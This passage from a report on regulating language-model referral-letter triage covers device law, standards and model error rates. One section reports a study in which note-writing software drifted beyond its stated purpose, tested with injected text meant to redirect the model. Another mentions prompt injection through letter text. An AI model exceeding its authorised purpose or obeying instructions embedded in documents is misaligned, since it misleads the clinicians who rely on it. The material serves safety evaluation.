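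MHRA's *Questionnaire on the Impacts of The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) says the aim is to make the scrutiny of each device more proportionate to its risk. The change may be small for software, which Latham & Watkins expect would generally stay in class I. Abreo's *Draft UK Medical Device Amending Regulations* (2026) notes that the draft has no separate rule for software and appears to treat it alongside other active devices. Diagnostic software would therefore still fall under Rule 10 (Casus Consulting, 2026). A supplier and a regulator who disagree today about whether triage counts as diagnosis could still disagree under the new law.

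Critics think the draft amendments are too lax. HSJ (2026), a trade publication for health service managers, reported that experts had called them "a disgrace". Under the draft, software that diagnoses a condition can face more scrutiny than software that treats one, so a company could certify its own chatbot for people with severe mental illness. A company selling letter software would have a similar reason to describe its product as managing appointments.

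Another part of the draft, as Abreo describes it, would make that harder by banning misleading claims about a device's purpose, safety or performance and letting the regulator judge the overall impression that words and images create. At present, the hospital itself has to compare the brochure with the instructions for use. It should do this before buying, because any difference is a sign that the supplier has not settled what the product is for.

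### Rule 11 in the European Union

Rule 11 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa at least. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Other software is in class I, apart from software that monitors physiological processes.

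Taken literally, the rule could put even the version that only makes suggestions in class III, since a missed cancer can kill. EU guidance softens the rule by making the class also depend on how much the output contributes to the decision. Software that guides the next step in care, including triage, ranks below software that makes the diagnosis. On that basis, software that sorts suspected cancer referrals would probably be class IIb, and software that sorts referrals for less dangerous conditions would probably be class IIa. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, reports that the rule's broad wording has put many products in a higher class than their makers expected.

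In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Rule 11. A Commission official quoted by RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, said the aims were to match the class to clinical risk and to avoid higher classes for software that has little effect on patients. Latham & Watkins note that some software would move down to class I. It isn't clear that triage software would, because the international categories that the Commission wants to follow are based on the seriousness of the condition as well as the software's role in the decision.

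The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. An AI system that is a medical device counts as high-risk under the Act if a notified body has to assess it, as is the case for software in class IIa and above. The supplier must then manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to apply to devices from August 2027, but Morgan Lewis (2026) reports an agreement to postpone them to 2 August 2028. The firm adds that manufacturers will still have to comply with both laws.

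Since August 2025, the Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU to document the models' capabilities and limits for developers who build on them. This documentation would help a supplier whose safety case depends on a model it did not train. The Act also lists emergency patient triage as high-risk in its own right. An outpatient letter system would probably fall outside that entry, though this would be harder for a supplier to argue if one of the system's categories was "emergency, within one day".

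These rules also affect UK hospitals, because the EU regulation applies in Northern Ireland, and Great Britain accepts devices with the European CE mark. Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026) reports that this will continue long term and that more than 90% of devices registered in the UK carry the mark. Two hospitals could therefore buy similar letter software, one with a certificate from a notified body and the other with only the supplier's own declaration.

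### The exemption in the United States

American law approaches the question from the other side, by listing software that is not a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes administrative software, including software for appointment schedules, which would probably cover the copying version. It also excludes decision-support software that meets all of these conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment;
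- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records;
- it supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The version that suggests a category could meet all four conditions. A scanned letter is not a medical image in the relevant sense, and a consultant can check the suggested category against the letter in a minute or two. The exemption does not apply if the same screen goes to a booking clerk, who is not a health professional. The last condition is difficult for language models to meet whoever reads the screen, because a model can write a plausible reason for its category that may not be what produced it.

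The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options did not qualify. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements on such software if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. "Suspected cancer pathway" might be the only appropriate answer for the man in the invented letter, but many letters have no single appropriate answer, as the disagreements among Roberts's rheumatologists suggest. The FDA also treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, because the clinician has no time to check its reasoning.

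The closest precedent for the reordering version comes from radiology. In 2018 the FDA authorised software that looks for signs of a major stroke on brain scans and alerts a specialist, and created a device type for products that prioritise scans. These products are class II, the middle of three American classes. By definition, they must not remove any case from the reading queue, and the ordinary process continues alongside them as the default. A missed alert should then leave the patient no worse off than without the software, as long as staff don't start to neglect scans that have no alert.

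The precedent has limits, because software that reads letters, unlike software that analyses scans, meets the exemption's first condition. But the version that reorders letters makes no recommendation that a clinician could review, so it probably falls outside the exemption anyway. The safeguard is worth copying whether or not the exemption applies. A hospital could let the system move letters up the pile but never down, or set a deadline for someone to read every letter. The deadline matters even if letters only move up, because the others then wait longer.

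The table gives the likely status of each version for suspected cancer referrals. None of these regulators has ruled on such a product, so the entries are inferences from the rules above.

| Version | Great Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copying** | Probably not a device | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| **Highlighting** | Depends on how it selects phrases | Not a device if it only retrieves text; otherwise class IIa or higher | Probably exempt if a clinician also sees the letter |
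| **Suggesting** | Device, probably class IIa | Device, probably class IIb | Exempt only if a clinician can check the basis |
| **Reordering** | Probably a device, class IIa | Device, probably class IIb | Probably a device |
| **Booking** | Device, probably class IIa | Device, class IIb or III | Probably a device |

### The dispute over stated purpose

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for hospital doctors, immediately objected to the MHRA's July guidance. The college argues that voice products do more than transcribe. It calls them "inference machines" because they identify, interpret and prioritise information to select what is important enough to include in a summary. If a doctor then bases a diagnosis on the summary, the college argues, the software has supported that decision, however it is labelled. The college also warns that regulators could treat similar products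 differently because companies market them differently, and that clinicians and hospitals will bear more of the responsibility for errors.

Until the guidance, NHS England would list voice products only if their suppliers had registered as class I device manufacturers. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, describes the new line as clear and proportionate to risk. Hospitals remain responsible for safe use, and NHS England and the MHRA ask hospital boards to review any change in a product's functions that might alter its legal status.

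techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) puts the industry's case. The trade association calls the earlier device requirement a cautious, interim position, and thinks it makes no sense to impose identical requirements on a note-taking tool and an algorithm that reads scans. It also points out that hospitals can still insist on device status when they buy. It was writing before the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its recommendations in September.

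The two sides are closer on safety than they seem, because class I status has never been strong protection. Class I manufacturers certify their own devices, and participants in the MHRA's workshop worried that companies were presenting this as a mark of quality. But device status does bring a legal duty to monitor a product after its release, which device law doesn't impose on makers of other software. A hospital that buys the copying version should put monitoring and error reporting in the contract, since it can't assume the law requires them.

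For letters, the college's argument is strongest against the highlighting version. If the software marks "No rectal bleeding" and "Weight steady" but not the test result, every highlighted phrase is accurate and the reader is reassured. Choosing what to show a busy clinician is a clinical judgement, even when the software adds no words. The argument is much weaker against software that copies one explicit request.

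### When a model exceeds its purpose

A language model may not keep to a product's stated purpose, even when the company has described that purpose honestly. TORTUS, a British company whose software writes notes and letters from consultations, measured how often this happened, and its results appear in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The MHRA runs the AI Airlock, which uses real products to test regulatory problems, but TORTUS did this analysis and wrote its own part of the report.

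The company split each note into short pieces and looked for any that were supported by neither the conversation nor extra text from the clinician. A second language model then judged whether each unsupported piece could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. If so, the company called it drift, meaning that the software had moved from documentation towards decision support. The company counted a note as showing drift if it contained at least one such piece.

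TORTUS tested two safeguards. The Shell checks the finished note against its sources and removes or rewrites unsupported statements. The Context Guardrail screens the extra text for instructions outside the product's purpose, such as a request for a likely diagnosis. The company tested them on simulated consultations, to which it added text designed to change the model's behaviour, and on real consultations, which it processed in the background without affecting care.

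| Notes with drift | Neither safeguard | Guardrail only | Shell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulated consultations** | 56% | 42% | 13% | 10% |
| **Real consultations** | 39% | 30% | 17% | 20% |

The Shell accounted for most of the reduction in drift. The Guardrail had no statistically significant effect in real consultations, probably because doctors rarely try to misuse the product, and the difference between 17% and 20% is not evidence that it does harm. With both safeguards on, one real note in five still contained drift, though only in a small part of the text. The average share of drifting pieces per note fell from 2.9% to 1.2%.

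TORTUS concludes that drift can move a class I product into "Class IIa functional territory", which is doubtful as a statement of law. Under the MHRA's July guidance, unintended outputs do not in themselves create a new intended purpose, although manufacturers must design their products to behave consistently with the stated one. The figures are better evidence about safety than about classification. They depend on a language model's opinion of what could affect care, and one sentence it flagged recorded advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the doctor had never given. Recording that advice is a serious error in a medical record, but it is not an attempt at diagnosis.

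Another limitation is that the measure covers only statements that the software added, so a note that left out the most important fact in the consultation could score zero. A low drift rate therefore does not resolve the Royal College of Physicians' complaint, which is partly about what these products leave out.

A hospital could test letter software more directly by collecting letters in which the stated and inferred urgency conflict, running the copying version on them, and counting how often its answer follows the clinical content instead of the GP's request. For the invented letter, the correct output is "routine". A model that returned "urgent" because of the patient's test result would fail, even though that answer would help this patient. If the model often did this, staff might come to expect it to catch such cases, although nobody had measured how many it missed.

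The supplier can make this kind of drift less likely by requiring the model to quote the exact words of the GP's request, and using ordinary software to confirm that those words appear in the letter and convert them into a category. If the hospital wants the system to take the test result into account, it should choose the suggesting version, state that purpose openly and ask for evidence that the system infers urgency correctly.

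## Software and risk-management standards applied to a language model

The second premise of the safety case is that the hospital has found the system's hazards and controlled them. Manufacturers of medical software usually do this by following international standards, and a hospital can ask to read the resulting records. A hospital that builds its own system around a rented model would have to produce those records itself.

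The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the five standards that matter most for letter software.

| Standard | Edition | What the manufacturer must do | Main records |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO 14971** | 2019 | Find hazards, control their risks and keep checking after release | Risk management file |
| **IEC 62304** | 2006, amended 2015 | Plan, build, test and maintain the software in a controlled way | Development plan, requirements, test results, change records |
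| **IEC 62366-1** | 2015, amended 2020 | Find out how people could misuse or misread the product | Usability engineering file |
| **IEC 82304-1** | 2016 | Specify and validate the whole product, and write its instructions | Validation report, instructions for use |
| **IEC 81001-5-1** | 2021 | Find and fix security weaknesses throughout the product's life | Threat analysis, vulnerability records |

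The other standards rely heavily on ISO 14971. IEC 62304 (IEC, 2015) requires software manufacturers to follow it and adds rules for tracing hazards to particular pieces of software. Misleading information counts as a possible cause of harm, so a wrong category on a screen can be one even though the software never touches a patient. IEC 62304 also gives maintenance, which includes editing a letter system's prompt, the same importance as development, because many incidents follow repairs or careless updates.

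IEC 62304 does not cover validation of the finished product, so a supplier could follow it fully and still sell software that misjudges urgency. IEC 82304-1 fills part of this gap. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, describes it as a standard for health software outside medical device law, though IEC 62304 also refers makers of stand-alone medical devices to it. A hospital can therefore reasonably ask for an IEC 82304-1 validation report even for the copying version, which is probably not a medical device.

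IEC 62366-1 concerns mistakes that a product's design makes likely. The manufacturer lists the tasks in which a user's mistake could cause harm, then watches typical users attempt them. When the model suggests a category to a nurse, one such task is rejecting a wrong suggestion. If the screen shows "routine" in large type and the nurse has to scroll down to reach the stool test result, some nurses will probably never see the result.

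IEC 81001-5-1 covers security. Text inside a letter may act as an instruction to the model. *Medical LLMs Exposed to Prompt Injection Risks* describes this type of manipulation as a documented weakness of language models.

### Safety classes and newer guidance

IEC 62304 requires more work on software that could do more harm. Software is class C if its failure could cause death or serious injury, class B if it could cause lesser injury, and class A if it poses no unacceptable risk. These classes are separate from the device classes I to III. According to *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304*, the requirements, and therefore the time and cost, differ greatly between classes A and B.

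When choosing a class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, which puts a system that handles suspected cancer referrals in class C. However, the manufacturer may take account of controls outside the software. If a clinician reads every letter before anyone books an appointment, the manufacturer could argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and choose class A. A hospital should find out whether the manufacturer relied on this argument, because it no longer holds if clinicians stop reading every letter.

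The second edition of IEC 62304 may not be published until 2029, according to the Johner Institute. The committee received nearly 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that the draft would merge classes B and C, replacing the three classes with two levels. A supplier cannot claim conformity with a draft, as IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) points out, so the 2015 text still applies.

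In June 2026 ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, which explains how to apply ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning, but ISO (2026) states that the document "does not apply" to devices that use large language models or generative AI. BSI's *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2* lists biased training data, poor explainability and drift among its subjects. The advice on bias and drift is still worth reading, but a supplier who cites the document as proof of good practice for a letter system is using it outside its scope.

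### A rented model as software of unknown provenance

Most medical software contains parts that its manufacturer did not write, such as an operating system or a program that extracts text from PDF files. IEC 62304 calls such a part software of unknown provenance (SOUP) if another company made it for general use, or if adequate records of its development are missing. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) notes that many open-source language models would count as SOUP. A commercial model rented over the internet fits the definition at least as well.

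In a class B or C product, the manufacturer has to identify each SOUP item by name, maker and exact version, specify what it must do and how well, and check its published defects for any that could harm a patient. These checks work well for the PDF program. The manufacturer might require it to extract every line on every page, then read that version 4.2 is known to drop text below a signature, which would remove the stool test result from the invented letter. The manufacturer can then install a corrected version or choose another program.

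Even the first step can be difficult with a language model. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* explains that vendors of commercial models may not disclose the training data or even a precise version identifier, or guarantee that the version stays the same. Next, the supplier can write a requirement such as "take account of every test result", but the model's documentation won't show whether the model meets it. The biggest gap is the list of defects. Model companies publish test scores and general warnings about mistakes, but nobody publishes specific defects such as "ignores 1 in 200 results below a signature".

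Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes how the outside model shapes behaviour on which safety depends, while the device's manufacturer may have little information about the model. MedTech Dive adds that the regulator may not know how the model works either.

The FDA raised this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is explicitly neither guidance nor policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that device manufacturers would have to evaluate their finished product, whatever the model's developer had done. Model companies could voluntarily send the FDA a file about a model, and manufacturers could refer to it with permission. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks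 Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that these files would be confidential, so a file might reassure the FDA without giving a hospital anything to put in its safety case.

A supplier can replace some of the missing records by compiling its own list of defects from its tests and requiring the model company by contract to announce changes. A model with downloadable weights solves the version problem, because the supplier can keep one copy unchanged, but the model's defects are no better documented.

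### The invented letter under ISO 14971

ISO 14971 distinguishes a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to the hazard. For the man in the invented letter, the chain of events could be as follows.

1. The stool test result appears below the GP's sign-off.
2. The model bases its answer on "routine appointment", "No rectal bleeding" and "Probably irritable bowel", and overlooks the result of 46.
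3. The system files an urgent letter as routine. This is the hazard.
4. Nobody corrects the category, and the man joins the routine list. He is now in a hazardous situation.
5. He waits for months instead of weeks.
6. If he has bowel cancer, it grows in the meantime. The harm is a worse outcome than earlier treatment would have given him.

Manufacturers next rate the hazard's severity on a scale they define themselves, often with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The worst credible outcome is death from a cancer that doctors could have cured, so this hazard goes at the top of the scale, even though most patients in the man's position do not have cancer.

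The probability of harm combines P1, the chance that the hazardous situation arises, and P2, the chance that it then leads to harm. The table shows both for 100,000 letters, under the simplifying assumptions that every urgent letter is a suspected cancer referral and that nobody corrects the system.

| Step | Assumption | Number |
|---|---|---|
| **Letters received** | | 100,000 |
| **Urgent letters** | 5% of letters | 5,000 |
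| **Urgent patients on the routine list** | 1% of urgent letters | 50 |
| **Those who have cancer** | 6% of missed patients | 3 |
| **Those whom the delay harms** | Half of those with cancer | 1.5 |

P1 is 50 in 100,000, or 0.0005. P2 is 6% of one half, or 0.03. Multiplying them gives 0.000015, which is 1.5 patients harmed per 100,000 letters. The 6% is Cancer Research UK's figure for all urgent suspected cancer referrals, and the letters a model misses may not be typical of those referrals. The other percentages are invented. A real file would need a source for each, and the 1% should come from tests on the hospital's own letters.

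### Fifty patients in 100,000 letters

A miss rate of 1% would be excellent by human standards. Human errors also increase with the number of letters. At the rate in the 2014 arthritis study, human triage would miss 975 people instead of 50, although that study concerned a different disease.

However, the 50 patients would be hard to find. If the system made no other errors, their letters would be among 95,000 that really were routine. A hospital that re-read 1,000 of these letters at random would have about a 59% chance of finding none of the 50. If the letters came from twenty hospitals with 5,000 each, each hospital would have two or three missed patients, too few to see a pattern. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to collect information after release, and in this example only the manufacturer could add up the cases, if the hospitals reported them.

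### Controls and residual risk

ISO 14971 ranks the ways of reducing a risk, and the manufacturer must consider them in order.

1. *Safe design* removes the cause. The referral form could have a compulsory box for the stool test result, so that ordinary software reads the number and the model doesn't have to find it in the text. More drastically, the supplier could build the system so that it never files a letter as routine.
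2. *Protective measures* catch the fault. The rule suggested earlier, which holds letters with a result of 10 or more for a clinician, is one. Having a clinician review every letter is another, if the clinician notices the error.
3. *Information and training* leave the fault in place and warn people about it. The instructions might state that the system can overlook results below a signature.

The third option, a warning in a manual, is unlikely to help a nurse with 80 letters to read, although its low cost makes it tempting.

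Suppose the hospital can't change the GPs' form and adopts the rule. If 30 of the 50 missed letters contain a stool test result of 10 or more, and the rule finds 90% of those, 27 letters would be caught and 23 would still be missed. With the same assumptions about cancer and delay, the residual risk would fall from 1.5 to about 0.7 patients harmed per 100,000 letters.

That estimate could easily be too optimistic. If the model missed a result because the scanner lost the second page, the rule will miss it too. If scanning caused half of the 30 errors, the rule would catch only 13 or 14 of them, and the residual risk would be about 1.1. The supplier should therefore test the rule on letters that the model got wrong, because the rule's success rate on all letters could be much higher.

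The manufacturer must also check whether a control creates new hazards. A rule that searches for numbers might flag an old result that the GP mentions for comparison. Enough such false alarms would delay the letters that do need a clinician.

ISO 14971 does not set an acceptable level of risk. The manufacturer chooses its criteria in advance, then judges the residual risk of each hazard and of all the hazards together. Onitiu and colleagues point out that EU law also requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". If a hospital's top claim compares the model with current triage, 0.7 means little until somebody has done the same calculation for the people who read the letters now.

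### Probabilities from simulation

Researchers have tried to estimate such probabilities through simulation. *Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework for assessing the novel scope* (2025) takes the example of a chatbot whose user may be suicidal. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, generated test data, and psychiatrists checked it. Fourteen open-source models, ranging in size from 270 million to 70 billion parameters, then had to detect suicidal thoughts, requests for therapy and exchanges that resembled therapy. The researchers estimated P1 and P2 from how often the models missed these.

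P1 ranged from 2 in 100 million to 2.6 in 10,000, and P2 from 7 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. If the lowest P1 were paired with the lowest P2, and the highest with the highest, the probability of harm would differ by a factor of more than a million. Larger models generally missed less, but there were notable exceptions, so a supplier can't infer a model's safety from its size.

The lowest figures warrant caution because no practical test could include enough cases to measure a rate of two in 100 million directly. A number like that must come from multiplying several estimates, so an error in any of them affects the result. The researchers present the method as a way to quantify uncertainty and expose assumptions, and do not intend it to replace a regulator's judgement.

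For letters, the part of P1 that depends on the model is the easiest to simulate. A supplier could generate thousands of variants of the invented letter, with the result at the top, in the middle of a sentence, below the signature or on a second page, and count how often the system files each as routine. This would produce roughly the missing list of defects. But artificial letters may be tidier than real ones, and Gemini often made mistakes when it generated the suicidal and therapy-like material, so clinicians would need to check the letters too. Simulating the model cannot estimate P2, because that depends on waiting lists and on how fast cancers grow.

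Results from existing benchmarks are hard to use in an ISO 14971 analysis because the benchmarks are not organised around safety failures. *MATRIX* (2025), which simulates clinical conversations, criticises them for measuring mainly the accuracy of diagnoses and treatment plans. For example, a score of 90% on medical exam questions gives no value for P1 in the chain above.

### Walking backward from uses to risks

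The worked example starts from a fixed use, sorting letters. Onitiu and colleagues argue that a language model makes this starting point unreliable. Under EU device law, the manufacturer defines an intended use, then estimates, controls and monitors the risks of that use, a sequence they call "forward-walking". They imagine software intended only to help GPs decide from X-rays and notes whether to refer patients for suspected lung cancer. If a GP asks it to rule out a lung abscess and gets an answer, the prompt has in effect given the software a new use.

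The risk from fabrications is also hard to judge. ISO's guidance allows a manufacturer to judge risk by severity alone when it cannot estimate the probability of harm, but an invented symptom might make no difference or might lead to a fatal misdiagnosis. If the manufacturer always assumes the worst, the whole product looks unacceptable, and if it assumes less, it may overlook a serious danger. Extra training can reduce some errors while leaving others, so the manufacturer has trouble showing that the overall risk has fallen. Onitiu and colleagues also expect new uses to emerge after release, when the manufacturer has less control over them.

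*LLMs in medicine require new forms of risk management* (Onitiu, 2025) proposes an alternative that starts with the model's abilities. The manufacturer first explores what the model can do within a type of task, and who might use those abilities and for what. It then identifies which specific questions the model can handle, what trade-offs each control brings and which errors will persist at scale, and uses these findings to refine the intended use. The paper stresses that this would work within existing EU regulation.

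For letter software, this approach would identify uses that the worked example leaves out. The model that picks a category can also output a suggested diagnosis or a comment on whether the referral was needed. If the screen displays the model's reasoning, a nurse might treat "probably irritable bowel" as a second opinion when it only repeats the GP's guess. A supplier who noticed this before launch could remove the reasoning from the screen or test its effect on nurses.

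Other parts of the criticism apply less to letters than to the lung cancer software. The supplier writes the prompt, so no user types a question, and ordinary software can reject any output outside the permitted categories. The hospital can also count missed urgent letters, so it need not judge that hazard by severity alone.

Smith and Price (2025), in *Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach*, reply that the problem is older than AI, since doctors have long used drugs and devices for purposes the manufacturer did not intend. They accept that language models blur the line between what a product can do and what it is for, but warn that trying to foresee every use could make regulation "unworkable". They would give health systems more of the responsibility for monitoring what happens in practice. This is persuasive for letters, since a supplier may never learn that a clinic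 has started booking appointments directly from the model's suggested urgency categories, while the clinic's manager could find out quickly.

### Are the standards enough?

The argument for keeping the existing standards is that ISO 14971 prescribes a process without specifying the technology. The new machine-learning guidance does not change that process, according to DIN's *Medical devices*. The SOUP rules already allow for components that manufacturers did not build. In the United States, Covington sees no sign that the FDA plans a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. The agency has also authorised UpDoc, which its maker describes as the first medical device software with a language model that patients use directly. But Hooper Lundy's *FDA authorizes first Software as a Medical Device incorporating a patient-facing LLM* explains that UpDoc produces diabetes treatment plans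 under protocols that clinicians define, so it is more constrained than software that reads any letter a GP might write.

The FDA, quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, recognises that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI, because there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test. One idea in the agency's discussion paper is to test a model's general competence and then try it in real conditions. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) compares this to a medical licensing exam. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) finds that earlier work on testing machine learning gives limited guidance for assistants built into other products, and proposes organising tests around six categories of risk.

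A letter system falls between these positions because its inputs are open-ended but its outputs can be limited to a few categories. The worked hazard suggests that the ISO 14971 process suits such a system reasonably well. IEC 62304 is a poorer fit because it relies on information about bought-in components that model companies mostly don't provide. A supplier could complete every required document and still have no evidence of how often its model misses a test result.

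A hospital should therefore ask for more than a certificate of compliance. The most useful documents would be the supplier's list of the model's known failures, the tests behind each probability in the risk file, and the reasons for the software's safety class. If the supplier has no list of failures, the hospital can start one by running ten versions of the invented letter through the system, each with the stool test result in a different place.

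## What models omit, invent and misattribute

The third premise of the safety case is that the system reads the letter correctly. A list of a model's known failures is more useful if it separates the kinds of error, because some delay a patient's appointment, others bring it forward, and no single check catches them all. Apart from mistakes about negation and doubt, the system can misread a letter in five ways.

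- An *omission* is a clinically relevant fact in the letter that is missing from the output.
- A *fabrication*, often called a hallucination, is a statement in the output that the letter does not support.
- A *misattribution* attaches a real fact to the wrong person or thing.
- An *error of time* treats an old finding as current, or a current one as old.
- An *error of weighing* gets every fact right but gives the decisive one too little influence on the category.

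The table shows how each could affect the man in the invented letter.

| Error | What the system does | Effect on his urgency |
|---|---|---|
| **Omission** | Leaves out the stool test result of 46 | Too low |
| **Fabrication** | Adds "has lost 6 kg" | Higher, for a false reason |
| **Misattribution** | Records his sister's bowel cancer as his own | Higher, for a false reason |
| **Time** | Uses an old result of 4, if the GP had mentioned one, as the latest | Too low |
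| **Weighing** | Lists the 46, then answers "routine" because the GP asked for that | Too low |

Inventions and omissions can each make a patient seem more or less urgent, depending on the detail. A fabricated "normal colonoscopy last year" would make the patient seem less urgent, and leaving out "No rectal bleeding" might make him seem slightly more so. But omissions probably lower apparent urgency more often than they raise it, since many letters are urgent because of one or two alarming facts.

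In this letter, the fabrication and the misattribution could lead a model to put the man on the right pathway for the wrong reasons, and a test that scored only the category would count that misreading as a success. A system that outputs only a category can make all five errors without revealing any of them, so a test of its reading must also require it to report the facts.

### Omissions and fabrications in summaries

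The most detailed count of these errors comes from consultation notes. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of mock GP appointments, using 25 transcripts in each of 18 experiments. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

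| | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors found** | 191 | 1,712 |
| **Share of sentences checked** | 1.47% of 12,999 in the notes | 3.45% of 49,590 in the transcripts |
| **Major errors** | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| **Major errors per 100 notes** | 19 | 64 |

The fabrications include 82 statements that were entirely made up, 56 that reversed a clinical fact, 33 that mixed up unrelated topics and 20 that gave a cause nobody had mentioned.

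Asgari and colleagues conclude that fabrications are more likely than omissions to cause harm, because a larger share of them were major. That is true of a single error picked at random, but a hospital has to deal with all of them, and major omissions outnumbered major fabrications by more than three to one. The 3.45% omission rate also understates the share of relevant facts that went missing, because its denominator is every sentence in the transcripts, including those with no clinical content.

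The prompt strongly affected the number of errors. In one comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4 a more detailed template, asked for all important negative findings and let it write "unknown". Major omissions across 25 notes fell from 24 to 10, and major fabrications from 4 to 1. In another series of prompts, major omissions fell from 61 to none. But errors increased when GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list. Those notes had 25 major fabrications and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 for a prompt that skipped the list. A supplier might well build a letter system with the same two steps, so this result is worth checking on letters.

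A hospital would probably see smaller improvements, because the researchers kept adjusting the prompts after seeing the errors on the same small set of consultations. A count of zero might not hold for 25 new ones. The researchers also all worked for TORTUS, the company whose drift figures appear above. Clinicians who wrote notes from the transcripts made slightly more fabrications than GPT-4 but fewer omissions.

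That version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, but later studies mostly find that omissions are still the bigger problem. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 fabrications. In the paper's own test, on hospital summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least one of two doctors confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) tested ten models on artificial patient records, and even the best missed about half of the relevant findings when summarising a chart. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) reports that omissions were also the bigger problem in lists of medicines, with every model and data format it tested.

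The gap between omissions and fabrications was much smaller in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), which covers 100 real visits to a hospital in San Francisco. Of GPT-4's summaries, 47% omitted something relevant and 42% contained a fabrication. Reviewers scored only three errors as potentially causing permanent harm or worse.

A summary of a long hospital record has to leave most of it out, and clinicians can disagree about what the summary should include. A one-page referral letter contains less to choose from, so a model should omit fewer facts. Assuming an omission rate close to zero would still be unwise, because the fact that decides the urgency category may appear only once.

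### Extracting facts from bowel cancer referrals

The closest evidence to the invented letter comes from *RAPTOR*, a paper by Abioye, Ashraf and colleagues from the 2025 MICCAI conference on medical imaging. Clinicians designed 111 artificial urgent referrals for suspected bowel cancer, with typing, handwriting, tick boxes and overwritten values. Text-recognition software read each form, then GPT-4o-Mini or DeepSeek-R1 filled in 42 fields.

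GPT-4o-Mini got 94.8% of the fields right and DeepSeek-R1 93.7%, in about a tenth of the time people needed. These averages weight all fields equally, whether they record the GP's telephone number or the patient's bleeding. Results were worse for the fields that matter for urgency.

| Field | GPT-4o-Mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| **GP's telephone number** | 100% | 100% |
| **Stool test result** | 88% | 92% |
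| **Rectal bleeding** | 92% | 61% |
| **Change in bowel habit** | 88% | 61% |
| **Haemoglobin** | 82% | 68% |
| **Weight loss** | 78% | 74% |
| **Iron deficiency anaemia** | 59% | 64% |

The percentages for the stool test correspond to 13 wrong answers from GPT-4o-Mini and 9 from DeepSeek-R1. Some of these errors may be harmless. For example, reading 46 as 48 would not change the pathway. Other fields are easy to score well on. Alcohol intake was missing from 91% of the referrals, so a program that always left that field blank would probably have scored about 91%.

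Some errors began before either model received the text. The recognition software sometimes read a handwritten "Y" as "N", and the models could not recover the original. If the "Y" answered a question about rectal bleeding, the models would miss a warning sign. Abioye and colleagues also report misread tick boxes, unit conversion errors in stool test results, and symptoms that the models misattributed.

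The system gives each extracted field a confidence score and sends fields with low scores to a person. Average confidence was close to accuracy, at 93.8% against 94.8% for GPT-4o-Mini. But this does not show that wrong answers get low scores. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to the stool test result in each of 100 letters and gets 10 of them wrong. Its average confidence matches its accuracy, but flagging scores below 80% would catch none of the 10 errors.

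The results for single fields suggest this is a real concern. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 97% confidence on the stool test and was right 92% of the time. GPT-4o-Mini averaged 61% confidence on the patient's gender and was right 99% of the time, so a flag there would mostly waste staff time. Abioye and colleagues leave measuring the flag's effect on triage accuracy and workload to a later trial.

The models were the versions publicly available in January 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The paper's risk review, conducted with an NHS group on AI quality, may stay relevant longer. Most of the risks left unresolved came from free-text clinical history, which makes up most of a referral letter.

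### When the facts are right and the category is wrong

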